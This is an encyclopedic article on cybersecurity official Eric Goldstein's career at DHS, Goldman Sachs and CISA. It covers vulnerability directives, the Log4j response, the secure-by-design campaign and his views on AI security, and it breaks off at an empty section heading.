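# Eric Goldstein's career in cybersecurity: Homeland Security, Goldman Sachs and CISA

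## Early career: Homeland Security and Goldman Sachs, to 2021

Eric Goldstein is a cybersecurity executive and former US government official. From February 2021 to June 2024 he was Executive Assistant Director for Cybersecurity at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), where he ran the Cybersecurity Division. CISA is the part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that defends civilian federal networks and helps protect critical infrastructure such as power, water, hospitals and banking. Goldstein had earlier spent about four years at CISA's predecessor and several more at Goldman Sachs. In mid-2024 he became head of cyber risk at another bank, Capital One.

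The CISA post matters because its holder directs the agency's cyber defense work and often speaks for it. Greig reported in *CISA official Eric Goldstein will leave agency in June*, for the news site The Record, that Goldstein was one of CISA's most prominent public faces. He often represented the agency when it announced an emergency order or a response to a large hack.

### What CISA is and what it can order

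CISA's powers depend on whom it is dealing with, and it has real authority over civilian federal agencies. A 2014 law, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA), provides for binding operational directives. The U.S. Code defines such a directive as "a compulsory direction to an agency", and one might require an agency to fix a software flaw by a set date. CISA can also issue emergency directives, which are faster, for urgent threats. Directives must follow the policies of the White House's Office of Management and Budget, whose director can revise or repeal them, and under the U.S. Code they do not apply to national security systems.

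Private companies own most critical infrastructure, and CISA mostly has to ask for their cooperation. The U.S. Code requires the agency's director to give private operators threat warnings, technical assistance and crisis help "upon request". The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes CISA as the national coordinator for infrastructure protection, overseeing partnerships across 16 sectors and offering free security services. There are exceptions. The 2018 law that created CISA gave its Infrastructure Security Division a program of security standards for chemical plants, and a 2022 law set up mandatory reporting of cyber incidents. But neither law let the Cybersecurity Division tell companies in general how to secure their computers, so a good part of Goldstein's later job was persuasion.

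Until 2018 the agency was the National Protection and Programs Directorate (NPPD), a branch of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). It began as a headquarters office of a few hundred employees and had more than 3,000 by 2016, according to DHS's *Cyber and Infrastructure Protection Transition Way Ahead* (2016), a reorganization plan written for Congress. It also had some 13,000 contract guards, because the Federal Protective Service, which protects government buildings, had joined it in 2009. Another office matched fingerprints and other biometric data for immigration checks. Employees complained that the cyber and physical security sides ran separate outreach and kept contacting the same companies. DHS wanted to rename the directorate Cyber and Infrastructure Protection and merge much of this work, but a clause in the yearly spending laws barred it from spending the money on such a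 reorganization without congressional approval. Congress reorganized the directorate in November 2018 and named it CISA instead.

The same law created the job that Goldstein would hold, originally titled Assistant Director. Congress changed the title to Executive Assistant Director on January 1, 2021. The president fills the post without a Senate vote. Its holder ranks with an assistant secretary, reports to CISA's director, directs the agency's cybersecurity efforts and carries out its work on the security of federal systems. The U.S. Code treats any older legal reference to the Assistant Secretary for Cybersecurity and Communications as a reference to this post, so the job Goldstein took in 2021 was legally the same position whose holder he had once advised.

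### Education and first jobs

Goldstein graduated from the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign and from Georgetown University's schools of public policy and law, according to his official CISA biography, *Eric Goldstein*. He practiced cybersecurity law at an international law firm, led cybersecurity research and analysis at a federally funded research and development center (an organization outside the government that does long-term research for it), and was a Fellow in Advanced Cyber Studies at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

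CISA named neither the law firm nor the research center and dated none of these jobs. Aspen Digital's later biography, *Eric Goldstein*, puts the law and research work before Goldman Sachs, most likely before 2013. Goldstein seems to have published little or nothing under his own name before 2021. His views on cybersecurity policy in these years are therefore mostly unknown, and the record consists of his job titles and what is known about the offices where he worked.

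### Four posts at NPPD, 2013–2017

CISA lists four posts for Goldstein at NPPD without dating each one. They appear to rise from a program office to the front office, though the list may not be strictly chronological.

He was a policy advisor for Federal Network Resilience, which worked with other agencies on their cyber defenses. Its staff ran the yearly reporting that FISMA requires and used the results to judge each agency's risk. They worked with the Office of Management and Budget on oversight, including evaluations called CyberStat reviews, and advised agencies on how to design important systems more securely. They also served as the contact between DHS and agencies for programs DHS wanted them to adopt, especially Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM), which uses sensors and dashboards to find unauthorized devices, known vulnerabilities and weak settings on a network.

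CDM was at an early stage. Ozment (2015), in *Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee that agreements to participate covered over 97 percent of federal civilian personnel, but that the first large groups of agencies would not begin deploying the tools until later that year. The government-wide dashboard was not due to be fully working until fiscal 2017. For most of Goldstein's time at NPPD, DHS had no single place to see problems across federal networks.

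As Branch Chief for Cybersecurity Partnerships and Engagement, he presumably worked with companies and other outside organizations. Where the branch sat within NPPD is unclear. By 2016, the Stakeholder Engagement and Cyber Infrastructure Resilience office handled much of this outreach, running assessments and education meant to prevent incidents or limit their damage. It had about 80 people at headquarters and five in the field nationwide. DHS also passed threat information to commercial security firms to help them protect their customers, and ran a voluntary program in which companies shared such information with the government. Ozment told the subcommittee that DHS could not achieve its mission without "a foundation of voluntary partnerships".

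Goldstein's third title was Senior Advisor to the Assistant Secretary for Cybersecurity. CISA's biography doesn't name the assistant secretary, but it was almost certainly Andy Ozment, who held the post from 2014 to January 2017. The assistant secretary ran the Office of Cybersecurity and Communications, which had 922 budgeted positions in fiscal 2016. Its 24-hour operations center received more than 97,000 incident reports in 2014, issued nearly 12,000 alerts and responded directly to 115 significant incidents.

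The office's most expensive tool was EINSTEIN, which monitors traffic at the edge of federal networks. Ozment compared its three versions to officers guarding a military base. The first looks out for a license plate, the second alerts colleagues to a suspicious car, and the third turns the car away at the gate. In early 2015 the third version, which blocks traffic, covered about a quarter of federal civilian traffic. In his budget for 2016, the president requested $463.9 million for EINSTEIN, more than four times the request for CDM, even though EINSTEIN screened for known or suspected threats and could do little against attacks nobody had yet identified.

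Finally, he was Senior Counselor to the Under Secretary, who ran all of NPPD, including the guards and the chemical-plant program. Suzanne Spaulding, whom the IBM Center for The Business of Government names as the directorate's head, held that post for much of this period. NPPD's leaders were then trying to turn it into an operational agency. Staff working groups made recommendations in 2014 and 2015, DHS sent Congress a plan in October 2015, and the longer report followed in March 2016. A counselor in that office would probably have dealt with the effort, but no public source describes Goldstein's part in it.

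### Goldman Sachs

After NPPD, Goldstein went to Goldman Sachs, where he dealt with the security rules that banks must follow. A large bank answers to financial regulators in many countries, which set cybersecurity requirements and send examiners to check compliance. Someone in charge of cybersecurity policy, strategy and regulation typically writes the bank's internal security standards, keeps them consistent with regulators' requirements, prepares the bank for examinations and helps plan how the security program will develop.

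Phil Venables, then Goldman's chief operational risk officer, described these concerns to the Senate Banking Committee in May 2018 (*Testimony of Phil Venables*). He supported strong regulators and regular examinations but wanted their rules harmonized, at home and abroad. He commended the use of the Cybersecurity Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a common scheme for organizing security work. Goldman Sachs tells clients that it builds its own program on that framework. Venables also said that the government could respond better to the financial sector's requests for information, and he proposed measuring the value and timeliness of what the two sides shared. Goldstein had previously worked on the government's side of that exchange. Venables told the committee that "we need secure products, not just security products", which is close to a position Goldstein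 later argued at CISA, but the testimony is not evidence of what Goldstein thought in 2018.

Accounts of Goldstein's title at Goldman Sachs differ. CISA's first biography of him called him "Global Head of Cybersecurity Policy, Strategy, and Regulation" and credited him with leading the development of the firm's cybersecurity risk management program. An archived version of CISA's *Eric Goldstein* gives "Head" rather than "Global Head" and describes him as leading a global team to "improve and mature" that program. Courtney's *Biden Cyber Pick Goldstein Already on Job at Homeland Security* called him "vice president and head of cybersecurity policy, standards, and regulations", which GovCon Wire shortened to vice president and head of cybersecurity policy. These titles are compatible, because vice president is a middle rank at Goldman, well below partner, and a vice president can head a function.

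Goldstein led an important part of Goldman Sachs's cybersecurity program, covering policy and regulation. Greig described the role more loosely, writing that Goldstein had been "running the cybersecurity program at Goldman Sachs for several years", probably because he was shortening a long title. A bank's chief information security officer normally runs its security. Ozment, who was also a partner, held that job from 2017 to mid-2020, according to Tapestry Networks' *Andy Ozment*. When Ozment left, Goldman gave the job to Venables on an interim basis, Claims Journal reported in May 2020.

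Ozment's career was similar to Goldstein's. He holds a doctorate in computer science from Cambridge and was senior director for cybersecurity in the Obama White House, where he was responsible for an executive order on protecting critical infrastructure and oversaw development of the resulting NIST framework. At DHS, his team responded to the breach of the Office of Personnel Management and to the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. *Andy Ozment to Step Down as DHS Assistant Secretary for Cybersecurity, Communications* (Edwards, 2016) reported that he would leave DHS on January 7, 2017. He joined Goldman that year and in 2020 moved to Capital One, where a hacker had taken data on more than 100 million people.

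| Period | Goldstein | Ozment |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2017 | Four posts at NPPD | White House, then assistant secretary within NPPD from 2014 to January 2017 |
| 2017–2020 | Goldman Sachs, cybersecurity policy, strategy and regulation | Goldman Sachs, chief information security officer until mid-2020 |
| 2021 to mid-2024 | CISA, Executive Assistant Director for Cybersecurity | Capital One, technology risk |
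| From mid-2024 | Capital One, head of cyber risk | Capital One, chief technology risk officer |

The two men have had three employers in common, and at DHS and Goldman they worked in the same field at the same time. Nothing in their published biographies indicates that either helped the other get hired. Few people have both federal cybersecurity experience and knowledge of bank regulation, and few banks want people with that combination.

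### The Biden transition

Goldstein returned to government through the transition after the 2020 election. An incoming president sends agency review teams to learn how each department works and to prepare the handover. Joe Biden's transition announced its teams on November 10, 2020, and Goldstein was not among the 22 people listed for DHS in Ballotpedia's *Joe Biden presidential transition*. The transition later added people to its teams. Five weeks after the announcement, *Biden expands agency review teams* (Cama and Bogardus, 2020) reported several new names on the lists for the energy and environment agencies, which the transition had posted because the law requires disclosure.

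Common Dreams (2020), a progressive news site, reported on December 15 that Goldstein was one of the later additions. Monica Maher, who worked on cyber threat intelligence at Goldman, was another. CISA afterwards confirmed that Goldstein had served on the "Agency Review Team" but did not say for which department, presumably DHS.

The additions drew criticism. Eleanor Eagan of the Revolving Door Project, which examines the corporate ties of government appointees, told Common Dreams that the transition seemed to be counting on people paying less attention to later names, and called the move "a troubling indication of what could be to come". The article described Goldstein as an 18-year Goldman Sachs veteran, but he was at DHS from 2013 to 2017. That error does not affect Eagan's complaint, which was about companies placing friendly people in obscure but powerful government jobs. But the complaint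 applies less to Goldstein than it would to a future bank regulator, because CISA does not supervise banks and he had worked for its predecessor before he worked for Goldman. He returned to the agency early in 2021, first as a senior advisor and then as head of the Cybersecurity Division.

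## Taking over CISA's cybersecurity division, 2021–2022

Goldstein joined CISA as a senior advisor in January 2021 and became Executive Assistant Director for Cybersecurity the next month. The exact day is uncertain because one CISA biography gives February 14 and a later, archived version gives February 19. CISA announced the appointment on February 22, along with those of Nitin Natarajan as deputy director and David Mussington as head of infrastructure security.

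The agency had no permanent director at the time. President Trump had fired the first one, Christopher Krebs, in November 2020, after Krebs publicly defended the security of that month's election. Goldstein spent his first five months under an acting director, Brandon Wales, during the cleanup of one of the worst known intrusions into federal networks. Jen Easterly took over as director in July 2021.

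### SolarWinds

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software many organizations use to manage their networks. Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service got into the company's systems and hid malicious code in an Orion update. Customers installed it because it came from a supplier they trusted, which gave the Russians a way into thousands of organizations. They then explored a much smaller number in depth and stayed hidden for months. The government found out in December 2020. At a hearing in May 2022, Representative Andrew Garbarino put the toll at "9 or more" federal agencies and hundreds of companies (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Securing the DotGov*, 2022).

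EINSTEIN screened for known or suspected threats, and a routine update from an established vendor did not look like one. The subcommittee's chair, Yvette Clarke, said the intrusion showed that the government's main cybersecurity programs had failed to adapt. In *Cyber EO Implementation*, his written testimony for that hearing, Goldstein (2022) also called the "status quo approaches to federal civilian cybersecurity" unsuccessful and argued that perimeter defenses can even help an intruder move about once inside.

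### The 2021 executive order

On May 12, 2021, President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on cybersecurity. It set deadlines for more than 50 reports and actions, according to The Record. Agencies had to encrypt their data, update their plans for using cloud services and turn on multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password. Goldstein traced every major part of the order to a lesson from SolarWinds or another large intrusion.

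Much of the work fell to the Cybersecurity Division. It had to help agencies move toward "zero trust", a way of designing networks so that no user or device gets access merely because it is already inside. CISA published a model for agencies to judge their progress. The division also had to spread endpoint detection and response tools, which record activity on individual computers and servers so that analysts can find intruders who have got past the network's outer defenses. CISA wrote standard playbooks for handling incidents and helped draft contract clauses requiring federal contractors to share information about breaches. It also promoted the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program, which Goldstein compared to a food label.

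Goldstein testified that by May 2022 CISA had met every deadline the order gave it. CISA had provided detection tools to more than 15 of the 101 civilian agencies. Asked about the rest, he told the subcommittee that deployment was in progress at 26 agencies and should be under way at 53 by the end of September. A new dashboard for CDM, the network-monitoring program, covered 65 agencies. Every agency had also signed an agreement letting CISA see data on individual devices. Goldstein said CISA had never had this much visibility before.

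These figures measure how far the tools had spread by counting agencies, which vary greatly in size. The total of 53 includes agencies where installation had only begun. Goldstein said that deadlines matter less than outcomes, but he gave no figures on whether intrusions had become rarer or agencies were finding them sooner. He predicted that the new tools would "dramatically reduce" the time needed to detect intrusions.

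Goldstein was least convincing on multifactor authentication. The executive order had required it by November 2021, but only 13 agencies had fully deployed it, according to PubKGroup's *CISO and CISA Report to Congress on Cyber EO Progress*, which took the number from a letter Easterly had sent in January. Just one of the 13 was a large agency covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act. When Representative Ritchie Torres asked what had happened since, Goldstein replied that nearly every agency with the capacity to deploy it had done so, but he had no number to offer, according to Federal News Network's *Leaders cite progress under cyber EO*. His answer left out agencies whose systems could not support it, which were presumably the hardest cases.

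Money was less of an obstacle than before, because Congress had given CISA $650 million in the 2021 American Rescue Plan. Some of it paid for the detection tools. When Representative James Langevin asked whether the agency needed anything else to speed up the work, Goldstein asked only that Congress fund the president's 2023 budget so that it could continue.

### The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog

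On November 3, 2021, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 22-01, which created the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. The purpose, CISA (2021) said, was to get agencies to fix the flaws that attackers were actively using. Under CISA's *BOD 22-01*, a flaw had to meet three conditions to be on the list:

- It has a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, the standard public register of software flaws.
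- There is reliable evidence that someone has used it in a real attack.
- There is a clear remedy, usually an update from the vendor.

Evidence that attackers have used a flaw comes from security companies, researchers, other governments and CISA's own work on incidents. CISA committed to listing a flaw within 24 hours of learning of such use. Agencies then had two weeks to fix it, or six months if its CVE number dated from before 2021. CISA could shorten these deadlines in an emergency. It granted no waivers, and an agency that could not apply the fix had to take the affected product off its network.

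Agencies had previously ranked flaws mostly by severity. A 2019 directive, BOD 19-02, set deadlines for fixing "critical" and "high" flaws on internet-facing systems, and 22-01 left it in force. But the usual severity score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. More than 160,000 flaws were on public record by then, and attackers had used fewer than 4 percent of them. Many flaws with high scores had been exploited only in a laboratory. Attackers also combine less severe flaws, using one to get into a system and another to gain more control. An agency that worked down the severity list could therefore spend months fixing harmless flaws and still miss the ones attackers were using.

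According to CISA's own statistics, 42 percent of the flaws that attackers exploited were in use on the day of disclosure, and half were within two days. A two-week deadline comes too late to stop those first attacks. The catalog can still shorten the period in which a known attack works, which is valuable because attackers keep using old flaws for years.

The catalog's coverage is another weakness. Four percent of 160,000 is 6,400, but the catalog had 1,814 entries with a due date in early December 2026, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV remediation deadlines*. CISA says the catalog exists to order repairs, so it excludes flaws without a clear remedy, and that it holds back reports it cannot confirm. Those are good reasons to keep a mandatory list short, but they also mean a company shouldn't assume an unlisted flaw is safe. CISA advises against relying on the catalog alone.

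### Log4j

The first big test came five weeks later, on December 9, 2021, when a flaw in Log4j became public. Log4j is free software that Java programs use to keep logs, and a huge number of products contain it. An attacker only had to get a program to log a specially written line of text, for instance by typing it into a login form. Log4j would treat the text as an instruction, fetch code from the attacker's server and run it.

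CISA added the flaw to the catalog on December 10, which gave agencies until December 24 to fix it. A week later it decided this was too slow and issued an emergency directive. Agencies now had until December 23 to find their internet-facing systems that used Log4j and patch them, protect them some other way or disconnect them. They had to report back by December 28. Finding the systems was hard because few organizations knew which of their products contained Log4j, which is information a software bill of materials is meant to provide.

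CISA said that large agencies had patched or otherwise protected thousands of internet-connected systems, and in January 2022 Easterly said it had seen no significant intrusions through the Log4j flaw. But in November 2022 CISA and the FBI disclosed that hackers backed by the Iranian government had used the flaw to enter a civilian federal agency as early as that February, about two months after the emergency order's deadline, through a server that nobody had patched. The hackers installed software to mine cryptocurrency and stole login credentials. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that reviewed Log4j as its first case, expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

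### Does listing a flaw speed up repairs?

Goldstein called the directive "an extraordinary success story" at the May 2022 hearing. He said CISA was tracking repairs to hundreds of thousands of vulnerable pieces of software across the government and had found that a small number of flaws accounted for most of the software still unrepaired. He added that companies of all sizes were using the catalog to decide what to fix first. His account did not establish how fast agencies would have patched without the directive.

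A comparison that CISA published in September 2023 is more useful. Federal agencies were fixing listed flaws nine days faster on average than unlisted ones, and 36 days faster on internet-facing systems. The catalog probably explains part of the difference, but listed flaws always have a remedy and often get a lot of press, so agencies would likely have fixed some of them sooner anyway.

Organizations in general do worse. Verizon found that they fully fixed only 26 percent of catalog flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before, and that the median time to a full fix rose to 43 days, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Most of these organizations presumably didn't have to follow CISA's deadlines, so this isn't a fair test of the directive, but it does suggest that publishing a list is not enough to get private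 companies to patch quickly.

The deadlines had limited force even for federal agencies. Agencies had to report their progress, but 22-01 did not penalize those that were late, as SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* noted. CISA's main way to press late agencies was a yearly status report to the Secretary of Homeland Security, the head of the Office of Management and Budget and the National Cyber Director.

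### The 2026 replacement

On June 10, 2026, two years after Goldstein left, CISA revoked Directive 22-01 and the 2019 directive and replaced them with Binding Operational Directive 26-04 (Toulas, 2026, *CISA tells govt agencies to patch critical exploited flaws in 3 days*). The catalog remains, but whether a flaw is listed in it is now one of four factors that decide how fast an agency must act. The other three are whether outsiders can reach the system over a public network, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether a successful attack gives partial or total control (CISA, 2026, *BOD 26-04*).

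CISA made the change for two reasons. Agencies had asked it to set priorities within the catalog, according to HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive*, because 22-01 gave a flaw on an isolated machine the same default deadline as one on a public website. CISA also said that AI may shorten the time between the release of a patch and the first attacks. The deadlines below come from CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide for people carrying out the directive.

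| Publicly reachable? | Attack can be automated? | Control gained | Deadline if in the catalog | Deadline if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 60 days |
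| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | No | Either | 14 days | Next major upgrade |

Every listed flaw still has a deadline of two weeks or less, so the catalog matters as much as before. The new directive takes the reasoning behind 22-01 further in one respect. With the 2019 directive gone, agencies no longer have to rank flaws by severity score, as Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* pointed out. The check for intruders also addresses a gap in 22-01, which required only the patch, even though a patch generally doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside.

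Tod Beardsley, who once ran the catalog section at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and is "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. IANS's *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) called the deadlines unusually aggressive, shorter than those of most mature companies, and noted that weekends and holidays count. On the day CISA issued the directive, Chris Butera, then acting in Goldstein's old post, told reporters that CISA had discussed the new deadlines with a few agencies beforehand, according to CyberScoop. At one large agency that CISA studied, 1 percent of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60 percent could wait for the next system upgrade, which is encouraging but only one agency's result.

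IANS also found the directive vague about what the check for intruders involves. CISA's separate guidance is much more specific, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. In it, CISA recommends identifying affected systems within two hours of a listing, saving evidence before patching and finishing a report within 72 hours. A small agency with few security staff may find these steps harder than patching.

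Agencies have until December 7, 2026 to start meeting the new deadlines, so it is too early to know who is right. CISA has already been moving at this pace. On October 27, it was giving agencies until that Thursday to deal with exploited flaws in PHP, a language that many websites run on (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*). The workload is also growing. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions to the catalog by November 27, 45 percent above its figure for 2025. In September, CISA ended its weekly bulletin of new vulnerabilities, a decision that *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot* (Kovacs, 2026) linked to the new directive.

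### The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative

CISA's directives don't bind private companies, but the agency needed their help. In August 2021, a month after Easterly arrived, it launched the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a voluntary group in which large technology and security firms plan with the government and share information during attacks. CISA brought members together to respond to the Log4j vulnerability, for example. Goldstein argued for this approach in his testimony, saying that industry is often the first to detect an intrusion.

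The early criticism was about what companies would get in return. At a November 2021 hearing, John Katko, the senior Republican on the House Homeland Security Committee, welcomed the Collaborative but warned that partnership with CISA "can't be a one-way street", according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Evolving the U.S. Approach to Cybersecurity* (2022). He said the government needed to get better at sending companies timely information they could act on. Venables had made much the same complaint on behalf of banks in 2018. Goldstein could point to the months around Russia's invasion of Ukraine, when CISA gathered reports from companies and from responders in Eastern Europe and published what it learned. He did not say how much of it was new to the companies that received it. At the 2021 hearing, the committee's Democratic chairman, Bennie Thompson, also asked whether a system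 that relied so heavily on voluntary measures was good enough for critical infrastructure.

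## Secure by design and the security of AI, 2023

The catalog and the Collaborative helped organizations defend software they already had. In February 2023, Goldstein and his director, Easterly, argued in the Foreign Affairs essay *Stop Passing the Buck on Cybersecurity* that technology companies should build safety into their products instead of leaving customers to cope with the flaws. CISA calls this principle "secure by design". By the end of the year, Goldstein was applying it to AI.

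### Who pays for insecure software

When hackers exploit a flaw in a program, the maker usually issues a patch and the customer deals with the break-in. Easterly and Goldstein wrote that Americans had come to accept products with "dozens, hundreds, or even thousands of defects". The burden falls mostly on consumers and small organizations, which tend to know least about the threat and are least able to protect themselves.

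Software companies that sell bad products don't lose customers the way other companies normally would. *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024), from DFRLab, a research lab at the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, gives two reasons. Buyers are poorly placed to judge how secure a program is, and makers pay little if it proves insecure. A company that delays a product to make it safer may therefore lose sales to a rival that ships first. In the essay's words, the incentives for developing and selling technology "have eclipsed customer safety in importance".

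Easterly and Goldstein compared this with car safety, where the government had forced manufacturers to adopt specific measures "with proven better outcomes". They wanted every chief executive and board to be responsible for cybersecurity.

Easterly set out the details on February 27 in a speech at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Unsafe at Any CPU Speed*, Easterly (2023) said that people once blamed car accidents entirely on bad drivers, much as they now blame a hacked company for failing to install a patch. She asked manufacturers to take responsibility for their customers' security, be open about their products' flaws and publish plans for making them safer. She said security features should come switched on and at no extra charge.

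Easterly thought the government's purchasing power was one of its best tools, and that regulation would help but would not solve everything. She also called for legislation to stop manufacturers from disclaiming liability in their contracts and to set higher standards of care for software in certain critical infrastructure. Companies that developed their software securely would get a "safe harbor", meaning protection from lawsuits. She gave this speech alone, so it is better evidence of CISA's direction and her own views than of Goldstein's.

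Industry responded more favorably than one might expect. Google (2023) quoted the essay at length and wrote "frankly, we agree", though it wanted governments to coordinate so that companies wouldn't face conflicting rules. Its post also used almost the same line about secure products that Venables had given the Senate in 2018, before he moved from Goldman to Google.

In *CISA Says We Need a New Cybersecurity Model*, the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, welcomed the diagnosis but disputed the words "proven better outcomes". It said there was virtually no evidence that existing cybersecurity regulation works, and preferred the handbooks for company boards that it promotes. This is a fair challenge to the comparison with cars, because engineers can measure what a seat belt does in a crash test, whereas hackers change their methods when a defense succeeds. There is still a good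 case for some measures, such as removing default passwords, which attackers can look up.

### From the essay to CISA's guidance

CISA published its first secure-by-design guidance on April 13, 2023. CISA's *U.S. and International Partners Publish Secure-by-Design and -Default Principles and Approaches* (2023) lists the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity authorities of six other countries as joint publishers. Under the guidance, a product is secure by design if its maker builds it to protect reasonably well against hackers. It is secure by default if it resists common attacks "out of the box without additional charge" (quoted in the National Law Review).

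Manufacturers often publish "hardening guides", which tell customers how to make a product safer. CISA and its partners wanted the safe settings to be the default, with "loosening guides" to explain the risk of changing them, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Publishes International Guidance on Implementing Security-by-Design and Security-by-Default Principles*. SecurityWeek reported that they acknowledged this would probably raise development costs, but expected manufacturers to spend less on maintenance and patches later.

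Multifactor authentication shows why defaults matter. Easterly said in her speech that 95 percent of iCloud users had it, which she credited to Apple's making it the default. Fewer than 3 percent of Twitter users and about a quarter of Microsoft's business customers had it. These services have very different users, so the default probably doesn't explain the whole gap. More direct evidence comes from Google, which from 2021 turned on two-step verification for hundreds of millions of people and said that many of them never noticed.

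Memory-safe programming languages take more work to adopt. In C and C++, a mistake can let a program write data outside the space set aside for it, which an attacker may be able to exploit to run code. Languages such as Rust and Java prevent most such errors. Easterly attributed about two-thirds of known software vulnerabilities to memory errors, although the best-known figures of that size come from products written largely in C and C++. She noted that most new code in Android 13 was in a memory-safe language and that Google had found no memory flaws in Android's Rust code. Replacing old code is much slower than writing new code in a safe language. CISA's *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* (2023), published in December with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from four other countries, urged companies to plan the change and was addressed to executives as well as engineers.

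An update to the main guidance on October 16 listed more specific practices. *Guidance Secure by Design Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk Overview*, a summary by the technology reseller Carahsoft, mentions eliminating default passwords, discouraging the use of unsafe old features and field-testing products. Shortly before the update, Goldstein told a Washington Post forum that customers "deserve to be secure" and should demand it as a right, according to Bennet (2024), in *CISA Executive Eric Goldstein Explains Significance of Secure-by-Design Guidance*. That asks a lot of buyers who can't judge a program's security, but the list of practices helps a little, since even a small school district can ask whether a product has a default password.

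### Voluntary promises and liability

CISA could not make any company follow this guidance. In May 2024, a month before Goldstein left, it launched a voluntary, legally non-binding pledge under which software makers promised to work toward several secure-by-design goals. If Easterly and Goldstein were right that companies neglect security because doing so is profitable, a pledge without penalties does not remove that incentive. The firms that sign may also be the ones already doing most of the promised work.

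The Biden administration partly accepted this. Its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 called for making companies responsible for insecure software, a subject so contentious that Dempsey (2023) called it *Cybersecurity's Third Rail*. That change required Congress to act, whereas CISA could publish guidance immediately.

Others thought lawsuits were the wrong tool, or at least not the only one. An article in Lawfare, a national security law publication, proposed that the government widen the requirements of the 2021 executive order and make vendors disclose how they develop software, so that customers could compare vendors. A supporter of liability, also writing in Lawfare, agreed that the administration could make useful progress without waiting for a new law. Both approaches put more pressure on companies than a pledge does, because a vendor that ignores a contract requirement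 can lose the sale.

The legal position had changed little by 2025. In another Foreign Affairs article, Easterly said that the United States had no enforceable baseline for software security and no penalties for insecure software, which made unsafe design "a rational business choice". She came close to admitting that CISA's campaign had not fixed the incentives. The campaign may still have had some effect, since some companies did change their defaults, but they might have done so anyway.

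It is unclear what remains of the program in 2026. Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, two senior advisers closely involved in it, left CISA in spring 2025, and the agency does not seem to have published an overall assessment of what the pledge's signers changed. CISA's website now marks the Foreign Affairs essay as archived, but this is weak evidence that the program has ended. The announcement of the April 2023 guidance already had the same label by June 2024, when the program was still active.

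### "A failed model"

Goldstein put the argument most bluntly at an event held by ISC2, a professional association for security workers, apparently on December 1, 2023. He said that "patch faster, fix faster" was "a failed model" because it did not account for how capable and fast attackers had become, according to CyberScoop's *CISA's Goldstein wants to ditch 'patch faster, fix faster' model*. Technology companies, he said, were passing their costs on to customers, who had to patch their systems and respond to attacks. He asked the companies to turn on multifactor authentication by default, give customers their security logs and adopt programming languages such as Rust.

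Goldstein was talking mainly about school districts, water utilities and small businesses, which he said would not "repeatedly succeed over time" against the attackers CISA dealt with. In the week before he spoke, hackers linked to Iran had forced a Pennsylvania water facility into manual operation, and a ransomware attack had made hospitals in several states divert ambulances. His remark was still odd, because his division ran the KEV catalog and its patching deadlines, but the agencies bound by the catalog have more staff and get help from CISA.

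The positions are also compatible because better design reduces the number of flaws in future products, but somebody still has to patch the products already in use. In its reply to the essay, Google called the exploitation of known vulnerabilities the most significant source of break-ins. Goldstein could sensibly run the list while wanting companies to release products with fewer flaws.

Goldstein's argument is in some tension with what he told Congress in 2022, when he cited the catalog's use by companies of all sizes as a point in its favor. If small organizations can't keep up with patching, a list of urgent patches helps them less than that suggested. His point about the speed of attackers also applies to large agencies. In 2026 CISA responded by requiring faster patching, cutting many federal deadlines to three days.

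### Goldstein on AI

Goldstein made most of his recorded 2023 remarks on AI within a few weeks at the end of the year. At the Cyber Initiatives Group Winter Summit, apparently in December, he said the speed of AI development created a risk that "we are going to unlearn some of the lessons of the past few decades" about secure software, The Cipher Brief reported. He wanted "a greater level of scrutiny, security, and control" for AI to manage the risk of unauthorized access or use, whereas some people had suggested looser security standards.

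Lai and Spring, who worked at CISA, had made a similar argument in August in a post on the agency's blog, *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*. They wrote that AI is a type of software and needs the same basic protections. For example, AI flaws should get CVE numbers, and AI models and the data they depend on should appear in software bills of materials. They accepted that AI has some weaknesses of its own. An attacker can alter an image so that a system misreads it, which might cause a self-driving car to misbehave. But an attacker who breaks into the ordinary software around a model can also change its output, so protecting the model alone is not enough.

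Goldstein also thought AI could help defenders. On December 1 he said he hoped it could speed up finding and fixing flaws in old code, identify hackers' methods and help programmers write secure code. Fixing old code faster would ease a weakness in the secure-by-design program, which did little about software already in use. In FedScoop's *CISA's Eric Goldstein on why collaboration is key to cyber resilience*, an undated video from his time at CISA, he also recommends AI for spotting anomalies.

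Experts at the winter summit thought AI gave defenders an advantage because it let them write and test protective code much faster and automate some monitoring. Goldstein called the balance "very fragile". He expected adversaries to keep improving and said defenders could squander their lead "if we don't design and deploy AI systems themselves securely".

### The Roadmap for AI and the joint guidelines

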